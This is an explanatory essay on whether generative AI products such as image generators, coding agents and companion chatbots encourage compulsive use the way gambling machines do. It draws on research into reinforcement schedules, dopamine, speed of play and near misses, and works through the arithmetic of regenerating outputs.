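# Compulsive use of generative AI products and lessons from gambling regulation

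## How gaming machines and generative AI products work

An electronic gaming machine is a computerised gambling machine, known as a slot machine in the United States, a fruit machine in Britain, and a poker machine or "pokie" in Australia and New Zealand. A generative AI product is a service that produces text, images, video or software from a user's description. Both return a result that depends partly on chance, often within seconds and often for a fee, and both let the user try again with one button press. Critics of generative AI therefore often compare it to a slot machine. Psychologists have studied gambling machines for decades, and regulators have tried many ways of making them less harmful. If the comparison is sound, people who worry about AI products could use much of what has been learned. Whether it is sound depends on how each product works.

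### One round on a gaming machine

The player puts in cash, a ticket or a card, chooses a stake, say 50p, and presses a button. The software subtracts the stake from the player's balance and takes numbers from a random number generator, a program whose output the player cannot predict. Those numbers determine where the reels stop. On most modern machines the reels are pictures on a screen, and the outcome is set before they stop spinning. The software then checks the symbols on the winning line against a pay table, a fixed list of prizes, and adds any prize to the balance, after which the next round can start immediately.

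Return to player is the average share of stakes that a game pays back over the long run. In *How can gaming machines meet their %RTP if they are random?*, Britain's Gambling Commission uses the example of an imaginary machine with three reels of 20 positions each, which makes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible combinations. Each reel has two of each of seven symbols, plus six blanks, so three of any given symbol can come up in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

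| Three of a kind | Prize | Winning combinations | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | £250 | 8 | £2,000 |
| Star | £75 | 8 | £600 |
| Bell | £45 | 8 | £360 |
| Melon, orange, lemon or cherry | £20 | 32 | £640 |
| All wins | | 56 | £3,600 |

If every combination came up once, players would stake 8,000 × 50p = £4,000 and win back £3,600. The return to player is therefore 90%, and players lose an average of 5p per spin. Only 56 of the 8,000 combinations pay anything, or about one spin in 143. A designer could reach the same 90% with many small prizes instead, but the game would feel quite different.

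The percentage is a poor predictor of the result of a single evening's play. A random game typically needs a million or more rounds to settle near its stated figure, according to the Gambling Commission. The percentage also applies to all stakes, including winnings that the player stakes again. On average, someone who brings £20 to the example machine and plays until it is gone makes 400 spins before losing it all, although the machine has returned 90% of stakes as designed. A losing run on a random machine does not improve the odds, because the chance of winning stays the same whatever happened before, according to the Commission's *Return to player*. Britain also allows "compensated" machines, whose software adjusts the odds or the prizes to bring the payout back towards its target.

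### One round on a generative product

The user writes a prompt describing what they want. If the product runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, it generates the answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt gives different results.

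When someone asks for a café name, a model might assign a probability of 60% to "Harbour" as the first word, 30% to "Copper" and 10% to "Little". If the person asks ten times, about three of the answers will start with "Copper". The probabilities of all later words depend on that first word, so one early draw can change the whole answer.

Developers can adjust how much chance enters through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.5 it squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%, which turns 60, 30 and 10 into roughly 78, 20 and 2. At zero it always takes the likeliest token. Consumer products usually keep some randomness, since text made only of the likeliest words tends to come out flat and repetitive. (Even at zero, tiny rounding differences between runs on busy servers can tip a close call.)

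Most image and video generators start with random noise. A neural network removes the noise in steps, steering the result towards something that fits the prompt. A number called the seed determines the noise. The same seed and settings produce the same or nearly the same picture, but most products pick a new seed each time by default.

The result then appears on the screen, and the user accepts it, edits it or regenerates, which means asking for another output from the same or nearly the same prompt. In software terms, regenerating is close to another spin. The two rounds differ most in their payout. A generative product has no pay table, and whether a picture counts as a win depends on what the user had in mind. The user can also improve the odds by writing a better prompt, which a slot player cannot do.

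Three types of product matter for the comparison, and their rounds differ. Image and video generators, such as Midjourney, take seconds to minutes per round and may offer several candidates at once. Many charge in credits, prepaid units that the product deducts for each generation. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, write, run and revise software on a user's instructions. One request can set off hundreds of model calls as the agent reads files, makes changes and responds to error messages. A round may therefore last a few seconds or several hours, and the resulting program either works or doesn't. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, offer an ongoing social, romantic or role-playing relationship, and a round is one exchange of messages. Some of these products let the user discard a reply and generate another, but there is no finished piece of work that would end the session.

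### What counts as compulsive use

Use is compulsive when a person repeatedly fails to limit it despite wanting to, and when it harms other parts of their life. Generative AI products have many enthusiastic users, and most use that looks extreme to others will not meet this definition.

Long hours alone do not meet the definition of gaming disorder. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that sorted online video gamers into four groups. The "passionate" group played for more than four hours a day and showed little psychological trouble. The "disordered" group played for more than six hours and fared worst. A "preoccupied" group had high anxiety and depression, but its playing time was not excessive. Playing time is therefore somewhat informative, but using it alone to identify problems would have flagged many contented players and missed some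 unhappy ones.

Solly, Albertella and colleagues (2025), in *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions*, describe a habit as a response that a cue triggers regardless of the outcome and that can feel automatic. They broadly describe compulsive behaviour as repetitive behaviour inconsistent with a person's overall goals, though they note that researchers have not agreed on a definition. Habits may contribute to it, as may craving or a need to relieve anxiety. A designer who clicks "regenerate" before properly looking at the first image has a habit. The habit becomes part of a compulsion if she is still clicking at three in the morning after resolving to stop at midnight.

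Useful reliance is the easiest of these to mistake for addiction, because people say they are "dependent" on tools they could easily stop using. In *Development and Validation of a Self-reported Questionnaire*, the psychologist Mark Griffiths (2017) criticised a 12-item scale of "Internet search dependence" for confusing the two. One item asked whether respondents would be upset if they could not find the answer to a complex question by searching. Griffiths found nothing in the scale about conflict, relapse or mood, and concluded that its developers had something closer to over-reliance in mind. Similarly, a programmer may rely on a coding agent so much that her work stalls when it goes offline, without being addicted to it.

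### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

The American Psychiatric Association recognises one behavioural addiction, gambling disorder, in its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5 (*Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions*, 2025). It lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further research. The proposed threshold for that disorder is five or more of nine symptoms within a year, including preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance and failed attempts to cut down (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, 2026).

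The World Health Organization (WHO) recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder in its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). WHO's *Addictive behaviours* (2020) defines gaming disorder by impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. The pattern must cause significant impairment and will normally have lasted at least 12 months. The definition of compulsive use given above is closer to this definition than to the DSM-5 list because both are based on control and harm.

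WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) also contains a residual code for "other specified" disorders due to addictive behaviours, and codes for hazardous gambling and hazardous gaming, which are risky patterns of behaviour that fall short of a disorder. Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder belongs to a separate group, the impulse control disorders (Billieux, Fineberg and colleagues, *Disorders Due to Addictive Behaviors and Impulse Control Disorders*, 2024). Neither manual names a disorder of AI use, and researchers dispute whether one exists.

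Even the category of gaming disorder is less settled than its inclusion in the ICD-11 suggests. Musetti and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of the gamers with a diagnosis had a different diagnostic status a year later. One review that Nagata and colleagues collected found prevalence estimates for internet gaming disorder ranging from 0.7% to 27.5%.

### Griffiths's six components

Researchers who want to test a new activity for addiction often start from a model that Griffiths popularised. Griffiths (2013), in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, counts any behaviour as an addiction if it shows all six of these components:

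- Salience: the activity becomes the most important thing in the person's life and dominates their thoughts, cravings and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person gets a "buzz" from it, or a sense of escape or numbness.
- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it for the same effect on mood.
- Withdrawal symptoms: the person feels moody, irritable or physically unwell when they can't do it.
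- Conflict: it causes trouble with other people, with work or other interests, or within the person, including a feeling of lost control.
- Relapse: the person falls back into the old pattern after a period of restraint.

Some components identify addiction better than others. In one sample that Musetti and colleagues cite, 77.3% of regular gamers met the salience criterion, which makes it nearly useless for picking out the few who need help. They report that several studies treat tolerance and salience as peripheral symptoms, and conflict and withdrawal as core ones. *How much online pornography is too much?* summarises a similar objection to mood modification, that it is too common to separate people with an addiction from people without one. A programmer who thinks about her coding agent in the shower, and uses it more each month because it keeps getting better, would meet a careless version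 of the salience and tolerance criteria even if nothing were wrong in her life.

Griffiths's model does not require loss of control as a separate component, but the definition of compulsive use does. His main example is the workaholic who has no wish to cut down and so never tries and fails, which he describes as "loss of prudence rather than loss of control". Someone who happily runs coding agents every night while their marriage falls apart could count as an addict under his model, but would not be a compulsive user in the sense used here. Although the narrower definition misses such people, it does not label as compulsive anyone who is content with how they spend their time.

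### From the gambler to the machine

Gambling researchers study the features of a game, which they call structural characteristics, as well as traits of the player such as impulsiveness or low mood. In *An Overview of Structural Characteristics in Problematic Video Game Playing*, Griffiths and Nuyens (2017) list the chance of winning, the size of the stake and the jackpot, the number of bets a player can place at once, the use of near wins, and event frequency, which is how many rounds of action and result fit into a given time. They count dozens of experiments in which researchers manipulated such features and found that they can prolong gambling. This research has practical appeal because regulators can order changes to a machine but cannot change the traits of its players.

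The features linked to problem gambling on slot machines may not be the ones linked to problem use of other products. Psychologists have looked for such features in video games, mostly through small surveys of volunteers. From this limited evidence, Griffiths and Nuyens conclude that the features most associated with problem play are slow ones, such as earning experience points or completing everything in a game. These are almost the opposite of a slot machine's quick spin. In one survey of 110 gamers, low general happiness predicted addiction scores better than any feature of the games did.

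The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did much to make machine design a subject of study in its own right. Her book *Addiction by Design* draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas, where she followed gamblers, machine designers and casino managers. The gamblers told her about the "machine zone", a trancelike state in which they lost awareness of their worries, other people and even their bodies. One of them, a hotel worker named Mollie, spent her pay in two-day binges of video poker and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. "I'm not playing to win," she told Schüll, according to MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*. Another gambler found wins irritating because she had to wait while the machine counted them up.

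Schüll found that people in the gambling industry worked to increase "time on device", the length of time a customer keeps playing. They talked about profit, which rose with longer play, and she did not think they set out to addict anyone. In Karagianis's profile *Big Losers*, she concludes that addiction is a relationship between a person and an object or activity, so it makes sense to examine the technology as well as the gamblers.

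An ethnography like this is good evidence of what heavy machine gambling feels like and how designers reason. It can't show how much of the harm any one feature causes, because Schüll had no comparison group on a different machine and concentrated on people who were already in trouble. For the people she met, money was mainly a way to buy more time in the zone, which undercuts the common picture of the machine gambler as a deluded optimist chasing a jackpot.

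Schüll also compared the zone with the absorption people feel when they paint, dance or write. The one large difference she saw was that a writer may come away with something good, while the gamblers came away drained and had made nothing. Users of image generators and coding agents often end a long night with a picture or a working program, while users of companion chatbots mostly have the conversation itself.

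## Unpredictable results delivered quickly

People who compare generative AI to a slot machine usually mean that pressing the button sometimes produces something wonderful and sometimes rubbish, and the user can't predict which. Psychologists studied unpredictable rewards in animals long before video slots existed, and much popular writing about addictive technology draws on that work, often loosely.

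### Pigeons, levers and ratios

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner reported years of experiments, mostly with hungry pigeons that pecked a disc for grain. A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. On a fixed-ratio schedule of 50, every fiftieth peck produces food, and pigeons typically pause after eating, then peck rapidly. On a variable-ratio schedule of 50, the required number varies from one reward to the next but averages 50. The birds then peck fast and steadily, with little pausing, because the next peck might produce food. The pause on a fixed schedule grows with the number of pecks required, so the two schedules differ much less at a ratio of five than at a ratio of a hundred.

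Popular accounts nearly always call slot machines variable-ratio, but the accurate term is random-ratio. Suppose one response in five is rewarded on average. An experimenter can build a variable-ratio schedule by shuffling the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and using each in turn as the number of responses required for a reward. After eight unrewarded responses, the ninth is then certain to be rewarded. On a random-ratio schedule, every response has a 20% chance of reward, even after eight failures, and a losing run has no maximum length. A gambler who thinks a machine is "due" is reasoning as if it ran on the shuffled list. Regenerating an image from the same prompt with a new seed is also random-ratio, because each result is independent of the earlier ones.

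Intermittent rewards also make behavior persist after the rewards stop. When food stops coming, animals that received it only occasionally keep responding for much longer than animals that received it for every response, which soon give up. Psychologists call this "resistance to extinction". One explanation is that it is hard to tell that rewards have stopped when they were already intermittent. For instance, the Gambling Commission's example machine pays on about one spin in 143, so a player has a 37% chance of losing 143 spins in a row when it is working normally. The player would have to lose about 427 in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%, low enough to suggest a fault.

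There is some evidence of the same effect in human gamblers. *High-frequency gamblers show increased resistance to extinction following partial reinforcement* found that frequent gamblers persisted unusually long after intermittent rewards ended. This fits the theory, but comparing groups of gamblers can't show whether gambling made people persistent or persistent people took up gambling. A person at a machine also differs from a hungry pigeon because each press costs the gambler money, and most gamblers know the odds are against them.

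Schüll's gamblers raise a further difficulty, because if they wanted the "zone" and not the winnings, the machine supplied it quite reliably. In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, the philosopher Lorenzo Manuali (2025) therefore counts only uncertainty about rewards, not uncertainty in general, among the features that make an activity more addictive. He thinks reliability matters too, at least in some addictions.

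### Why an uncertain reward might keep its pull

The pigeon experiments show a pattern of behaviour but do not explain it. *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* (Zack, St. George and Clark, 2020) proposes an explanation based on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. In a standard model of learning, dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error, r − V, which is the difference between the reward received, r, and the reward expected, V. After each experience, V moves a little towards r. If juice always follows a light, V rises until it equals r, and the juice stops producing a burst of dopamine activity. Addictive drugs keep producing these bursts, however well the user predicts them, because they act directly on the dopamine system.

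Uncertainty may have a similar effect without a drug. Suppose a win is worth 1 and comes with probability p. The player's expectation settles at p, so every win brings an error of 1 − p and every loss an error of −p. These errors average zero, but they don't shrink with experience. At p = 0.2, a win on the thousandth round still brings an error of 0.8. The variance of the errors, p(1 − p), is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the reward is certain or impossible.

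Zack and colleagues describe a well-known experiment that fits this pattern. Fiorillo and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that saw pictures signalling a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice. When the outcome was uncertain, the neurons' activity climbed steadily between the picture and the moment the juice was due, and it climbed most at 50%. This wait resembles the few seconds when a slot machine's reels spin. However, later work suggests that the climb may depend on a signal that the reward is getting closer as well as on uncertainty. The monkeys' licking of the spout also increased with the chance of juice, rather than peaking at 50% as the neurons' activity did.

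Robinson and colleagues found evidence in rats that uncertainty changes behaviour. They made the link between a lever and a reward unreliable and varied the reward's size. Unlike rats trained with predictable rewards, these rats became increasingly drawn to the lever itself, first looking at it, then approaching, sniffing and finally biting it.

Zack and colleagues acknowledge that much of daily life is uncertain and most of it is not addictive. They respond that the pull of uncertainty also depends on the individual's state, such as an animal's hunger or a gambler's debt and distress. They also describe ways for a game to add further uncertainty, such as varying the size or timing of the reward, or offering unlimited versions of it. They were describing games, but an image generator that never produces the same picture twice fits the last of these fairly well.

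### The "Engineered highs" proposal

Uncertainty alone can't explain why a slot machine is more dangerous than a lottery ticket, since the lottery's outcome is at least as uncertain. In *Engineered highs*, Luke Clark and Martin Zack (2023) propose variability of reward and frequency of exposure as potential prerequisites for an activity to become addictive without a drug. Someone who enters a lottery twice a week sees 104 draws in a year. At 12 spins a minute, a slot player gets through 104 rounds in less than nine minutes, repeating whatever effect each surprise has on the dopamine system far more often.

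Clark and Zack extend the argument to video games, online shopping, social media and pornography. They think infinite scrolling and personalised recommendations create new kinds of variable reward. They also think the timing of uncertainty matters, especially how it is resolved. The University of British Columbia's Centre for Gambling Research, which Clark directs, calls this resolution "crucial" and says that uncertainty loses much of its appeal without it. A slot machine resolves the uncertainty within seconds, and an image generator does so when the picture appears. With a coding agent, the user may not know for days whether the program works.

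Clark and Zack based their theory on a review of other people's experiments, and they present the two ingredients as *potential* prerequisites. Tests on newer products have not supported the wider theory especially well. Gunschera et al. (2026) looked for the pattern that dopamine-based accounts of addiction predict, in which people come to want something more than they like it. In one experiment with 235 people, they compared how hard participants worked for normal and deliberately less appealing TikTok content. Wanting was no higher in people who reported being addicted to TikTok. The researchers did find a gap between wanting and liking, but it came from reduced liking and was unrelated to how addicted people said they were. This doesn't refute Clark and Zack, since the experiment did not manipulate variability or frequency, but it does show the risk of assuming that a mechanism inferred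 from gambling operates in every app with unpredictable content.

### What speed does to gamblers

The claim about frequency is easier to test, because researchers can slow down a gambling machine and leave everything else alone. Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, found nine experiments and two qualitative studies published over 25 years. Seven of the experiments compared specific speeds:

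| Players and setting | Seconds per game | Found with faster play | No clear effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 gamblers, Australian laboratory | 3.5 or 5 | More excitement, stronger preference, more games | Money spent |
| 779 gamblers, Australian venues | 3.5 or 5 | Little | Time, bets placed, money lost |
| Over 400 gamblers, Sydney venues | 3 or 5 | Higher satisfaction | Intention to keep playing |
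| 43 mostly occasional gamblers, Quebec laboratory | 5 or 15 | More games, and players underestimated how many | Time, money, concentration |
| 15 pathological and 15 non-problem gamblers, Danish laboratory | 2 or 3 | A wider gap between the groups in excitement and persistence | Which group played longer |
| 10 gamblers in treatment, Spanish laboratory | 2 or 10 | More games | Winnings |
| 59 students, Norwegian laboratory | 0.4, 1.7 or 3 | Larger bets among at-risk players | Average bet and enjoyment overall |

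Gamblers mostly like faster games, though the Norwegian students were an exception. The evidence that speed changes their behaviour is weaker. Harris and Griffiths see a general trend towards more bets, longer play and greater difficulty stopping in faster games, particularly among problem gamblers. The largest experiment, by Sharpe and colleagues, found almost no effect, but it included too few problem gamblers to analyse whether speed affected them differently.

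Playing more games doesn't necessarily mean playing for longer. In Chóliz's Spanish experiment, people placed more bets on the faster machine, playing 56 games at two seconds each compared with 39 at ten seconds. If the games took exactly that long, people spent about two minutes on the faster machine and six and a half on the slower one.

Linnet and colleagues' Danish experiment gives the most striking support for the idea that speed harms vulnerable players in particular. With two-second games, nine of the 15 pathological gamblers played until the experimenters told them to stop, compared with one of the 15 others. With three-second games the numbers were six and three, a difference that chance could explain. But the researchers did not control how often the two machines paid. The groups were also so small that a couple of people behaving differently would have changed the results.

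Speed might matter because a player who has no pause between rounds has no time to reconsider. In experiments that Harris and Griffiths cite, problem gamblers who had to wait five seconds between rounds did not keep playing longer than other people. The pause may have given them time to think, or it may just have made the game duller.

Harris, Griffiths and two colleagues later tested self-control more directly, as described in Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self-control even among non-problem gamblers, experimental study shows* (2020). Fifty regular gamblers without gambling problems bet real money on a simulated slot machine at five speeds. They had to hold back from responding when a particular colour appeared, and did so significantly worse at faster speeds, yet reported feeling in control throughout. This is worrying because people who don't notice a loss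 of control have little reason to take a break. However, any fast, repetitive task makes the next press harder to withhold. Withholding a press is also different from ending a session, and the experiment did not test whether people who slipped more often gambled for longer than they had intended.

"Fast" may also mean different things to different people. Worhunsky and Rogers (2018), in *An initial investigation of individual rate-of-play preferences*, let 72 men who gambled regularly choose between pairs of simulated machines that differed only in speed. Their preferred times per game ranged from 0.3 to 7.3 seconds and were unrelated to the severity of their gambling problems. The men then tended to gamble in riskier ways when machines ran faster than they preferred, and in less risky ways when machines ran slower. The procedure did not find a precise preference for more than half the men,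 so the individual figures are rough. If the result holds up, no single speed separates safe products from dangerous ones.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If each generated image independently has a probability p of being usable, a user who keeps regenerating until she gets a usable one needs 1/p attempts on average. She always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p she has to start again, so the expected number of attempts E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E. If each attempt costs c, a usable image costs c/p on average. The chance of having no usable image after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ.

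With p = 0.2, users need five tries on average, but by chance alone about a third will still have nothing after five tries, and about 11% after ten. The other rows below use the same formulas, with a price of 10 cents per try.

| Chance of a usable output | Average tries | Average cost | Still empty-handed after ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $2.00 | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | $0.50 | 11% |
| 50% | 2 | $0.20 | 0.1% |
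| 90% | 1.1 | $0.11 | Practically none |

Another try is worth making if pv > c, where p is the chance of success, v is the value of success to the user and c is the cost of the try. At a 20% chance and 10 cents per try, that means any picture worth more than 50 cents to her. Money already spent does not enter the formula, so if p, v and c stay the same, a user for whom the first try was worthwhile should keep going until she succeeds, even if she is unlucky enough to need 20 attempts, which would look a lot like compulsion from the outside.

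The same persistence on the example gaming machine loses an average of 5p per spin, and playing longer does not make the bets profitable. The operator of a generative product sets the price, but a picture's value depends on what the user wants it for and can easily exceed the cost. This is the largest difference between regenerating and gambling, and many comparisons of the two leave it out.

Another try can still be worth less than its price. The user rarely knows p, and for some requests it is close to zero because the model can't do what she wants. If she starts out considering every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after n failures her estimated chance of success on the next try should fall to 1/(n + 2). After ten failures it is one in twelve, so an eleventh try makes sense only if success is worth more than 12 times the price of a try. A user who learns from failure will eventually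 give up or change the prompt, while one who believes that a good result is due will keep retrying the same prompt.

Many users also keep going after they have something usable, hoping for something better. Suppose that each picture's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect, and that the best so far has quality b. Another try then improves on it by an average of (1 − b)²/2. If a try costs 2% of what a perfect picture is worth, the user should stop once she has a picture of quality 0.8. At 0.9, the expected improvement is only 0.5%, so another try returns an average of 25% of what she spends on it, compared with 90% for the example slot machine.

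Her time is also part of c. If a designer earns $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds waiting for and judging each picture, her time adds 50 cents to the 10-cent fee. At p = 0.2, a usable picture then costs her $3.00 on average, of which $2.50 is her time, which doesn't appear on a bill.

### From lab rats to "dark addiction patterns"

The comparison between generative AI and gambling appeared soon after image generators became popular. In *Operant Conditioning in Generative AI Image Creation*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2023) described himself as a lab rat pressing a lever. The image generator Midjourney had produced a beautiful skull from a simple prompt, then failed badly at drawing a push-button telephone, and he kept entering prompts in the hope of another success. He did not feel this way about chatbots, which almost always gave him something reasonable. He considered the random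 rewards of slot machines a deliberate trick, but he attributed the erratic quality of the images to the limits of the technology and did not accuse the designers of trying to addict anyone.

A month later another writer, Bleckley, looked at online galleries that display AI images next to their prompts. The images often lacked whole concepts from the prompts, such as a mystical dragon. Bleckley called the process "a picture-making slot machine" whose users keep pulling the arm until they win something, though not what they asked for. People who decide what counts as a win after seeing the result will win more often, but they may have no clear point at which to stop.

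People in Japan usually compare generative AI to gacha, mobile games in which players pay for random draws of characters or items. Đorđe P reports in *Is generative AI art linked to gambling addiction?* that the discussion took off when a graphic designer posted an AI picture and wrote of having "hit the jackpot" with a prompt. Another user's reply that this made it sound like gacha drew more than 14,000 likes. A published manga artist then suggested that many people were hooked on generating images until they hit the jackpot. Others objected that all creative work involves a gap between what the artist intends and what comes out. This is true, but a painter discovers the gap over hours and learns something from closing it, while a user who presses "regenerate" on the same prompt sees it in seconds and may learn nothing.

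The idea reached the academic literature on chatbots with M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon (2025), in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, a short paper at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. They identified four design patterns that might encourage addiction:

- Non-deterministic responses, which create uncertainty about the reward and so, they argue, tend to increase dopamine release as slot machines do.
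- Immediate and visual presentation, such as word-by-word display, which they compare to the graphics on a slot machine that signal a coming reward.
- Notifications, including emails that make the chatbot seem to care about the user.
- Empathetic and agreeable responses, which act as social rewards.

Shen and Yoon infer these effects from research on the brain and on other technologies. They did not measure dopamine, compulsive use or anything else in chatbot users. Shen, Huang and colleagues later studied Reddit posts for *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) and found users' accounts that matched two of the patterns, agreeable replies and instant feedback. They do not report a match for non-deterministic replies. The main attraction they describe is that users can get exactly what they want with little effort, which is almost the opposite of a slot machine's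 appeal.

The first pattern also does not distinguish variation in a chatbot's output from variation in its usefulness. If a chatbot answers the same question twice with the same facts in different words, the answers are equally useful. Random output makes the reward uncertain only when some outputs are noticeably better than others. A chatbot with the randomness switched off could still surprise its users, because they would not know in advance how well it would answer a new question.

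The comparison of word-by-word display with slot machine graphics is weak for a different reason. Word-by-word display may build anticipation, but it also lets people start reading an answer before the model has finished it and stop a bad answer halfway. The spinning reels have no such practical use, because the result is already fixed when they start to spin.

### How well the likeness holds

Nielsen was right that the randomness of generative AI is a by-product. A slot designer chooses how often each prize comes up. An AI developer can change the temperature, but how often users are satisfied depends mostly on the model's ability and on what they ask for. This difference matters for deciding whether a company has manipulated its customers, but less for the psychology, because if uncertain rewards encourage persistence, they should do so whether or not anyone planned them.

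Better models raise p, and image generators have improved a great deal since Nielsen's failed telephone, but this does not necessarily make them less like gambling. Uncertainty is highest when a tool succeeds half the time, and it is equally low at success rates of 5% and 95%. A model that improves from 5% to 50% on some task therefore becomes more like the uncertain condition in the monkey experiment. Users may also respond to better tools by attempting harder things, which would keep their success rate in the middle. Offering several candidates at once can also move the success rate toward the middle. If each picture has a 20% chance of being usable, a set of four has a 59% chance of containing at least one usable picture.

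Speed varies even more between products. Nielsen waited about ten seconds for a picture, which would count as slow in most of the gambling experiments. A coding agent may work for half an hour, so a user who runs only one at a time has plenty of opportunity to reflect or stop. But many people run several at once. Ten agents on half-hour tasks deliver a result every three minutes on average, though matching a slot machine's 12 rounds a minute would take 360 agents.

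Waiting for an agent also differs from gambling in its reward schedule. The gambler's reward depends on how often he presses the button (a ratio schedule), but checking on an agent more often does not make it finish sooner. A check is rewarded only after an unpredictable amount of time has passed, which is close to what psychologists call a variable-interval schedule. Medical Xpress gives the example of an employee whose boss drops in at random moments. Animals respond steadily on such schedules, but at a lower rate than on ratio schedules. If coding agents encourage a compulsive habit, it may resemble checking email all evening more than playing a slot machine.

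No published experiment appears to have varied the unpredictability of an AI product's output and measured how long people kept using it. Experiments on heavy use are feasible, as a trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) shows. The trial followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, but it varied whether the chatbot used text or voice and what people talked about. Claims that unpredictability makes AI use compulsive therefore rest on analogy with gambling and animal research.

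Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give two groups the same image tool and draw the pictures from a collection that other people had already rated. One group would always get pictures of middling quality, while the other would get a mix of excellent and poor ones with the same average rating. Counting regenerations would not be enough, because people in the second group could reasonably keep trying in the hope of an excellent picture. The researchers would need to see whether people continued after another try was no longer worthwhile, or past a limit they had set for themselves beforehand.

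## Near misses, disguised losses and the feeling of control

Two gaming machines with the same speed and return to player can still feel quite different. One may produce more losses that look like wins, play louder sounds for small payouts, or have a button that seems to influence the reels. Gambling researchers have studied whether such features make players misjudge how well they are doing. People who use generative AI similarly have to judge, after every attempt, whether it brought them closer to what they want.

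### Near misses

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two cherries followed by a lemon. Many occur by chance. On the Gambling Commission's example machine, the first two reels match and the third doesn't on 7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.3% of spins, or nine near misses for every win. Manufacturers can increase the number by weighting the reels so that they often stop right beside a jackpot symbol. A near miss doesn't help predict the next spin, but B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that it might encourage people to keep playing, at no cost to the machine's owner.

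*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies published between 1991 and 2015, 41 of which covered near misses. Nearly every study that measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, found a rise after near misses. Players often disliked near misses, yet nine studies reported that they affected the motivation to play or persist. The findings on behaviour were much less consistent. Three studies linked near misses to longer sessions, while three others found no difference in the number of games played. After a near miss, players bet more in one study, less in another and the same in a third.

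*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) points out that some of the best-known positive results also have problems. In a much-cited experiment by Côté and colleagues, after the wins stopped, people who kept seeing near misses played longer than people who saw none. But before the wins stopped, a near miss had come just before every win. There were 12 near misses and nine wins, so players had a 75% chance of winning on the spin after a near miss. They had good reason to take near misses as encouragement, which they would not have on a real machine.

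Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. Eight pigeons pecked for food on a random-ratio schedule, with three coloured circles standing in for reels. When the food stopped, the researchers replaced the winning display with either near misses or "far misses", in which the first circle was the wrong one. The birds pecked about as long in both conditions. In a similar experiment with students, the wins secretly ended at the 300th game. Among the 178 students who continued past that point, near misses did not significantly prolong play either.

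These null results are not conclusive. The students paid 5 cents a game for a one-in-five chance of winning 40 cents. Until the wins stopped, the game returned 160% of stakes, far more than any casino would offer. In another experiment, even a signal that reliably predicted food did not keep pigeons pecking once the food had gone, so the method may be poor at detecting this sort of effect.

The type of near miss may also matter. In *Autonomic responses during Gambling* (2022), Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues had 270 young Swedes play 60 rounds on a simulated two-reel machine and rate after each round how much they wanted to continue. Near misses raised arousal slightly more than other losses did, but the average wish to continue was almost the same, at 4.13 out of 10 after near misses and 4.11 after other losses. It was higher when the reel stopped just short of the winning position (4.36)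 than when it went just past it (3.90). Hardly any of the participants had gambling problems, so the experiment can't show how problem gamblers would react. Overall, the research shows that people notice and respond to near misses, but it only weakly supports the common claim that near misses keep them gambling.

The AI counterpart of a near miss is an output that is nearly right, such as a program that starts and then crashes, or a good portrait in which one hand has six fingers. Unlike a near miss on a slot machine, it can be useful. Pisklak and colleagues give the example of a novice practising basketball free throws, for whom a ball that almost goes in is helpful feedback. Code that almost runs is usually more like the free throw, because the error message often identifies the faulty line and the next attempt can start from a program that mostly works. A user who regenerates the portrait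 from the same prompt with a new seed gets no such benefit, because the next picture doesn't build on the last one.

Suppose a request has ten parts and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. All ten are right in 11% of outputs and exactly nine in 27%, so these near misses are about two and a half times as common as successes. A near miss is progress only if the user keeps the parts that work. A user who does so and redoes only the rest needs about 2.3 rounds on average to get all ten right, while one who starts again each time needs 9.3.

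The calculation assumes that repairing one part doesn't affect the others, but in software it often does. A coding agent may fix the login page and break the search box. The last fault may also come from the basic design, in which case passing nine tests out of ten is a poor guide to how much work remains. Someone who types "still broken, fix it" six times may see six different near misses and be no closer to a working program. She can find out by checking whether the list of failures is getting shorter.

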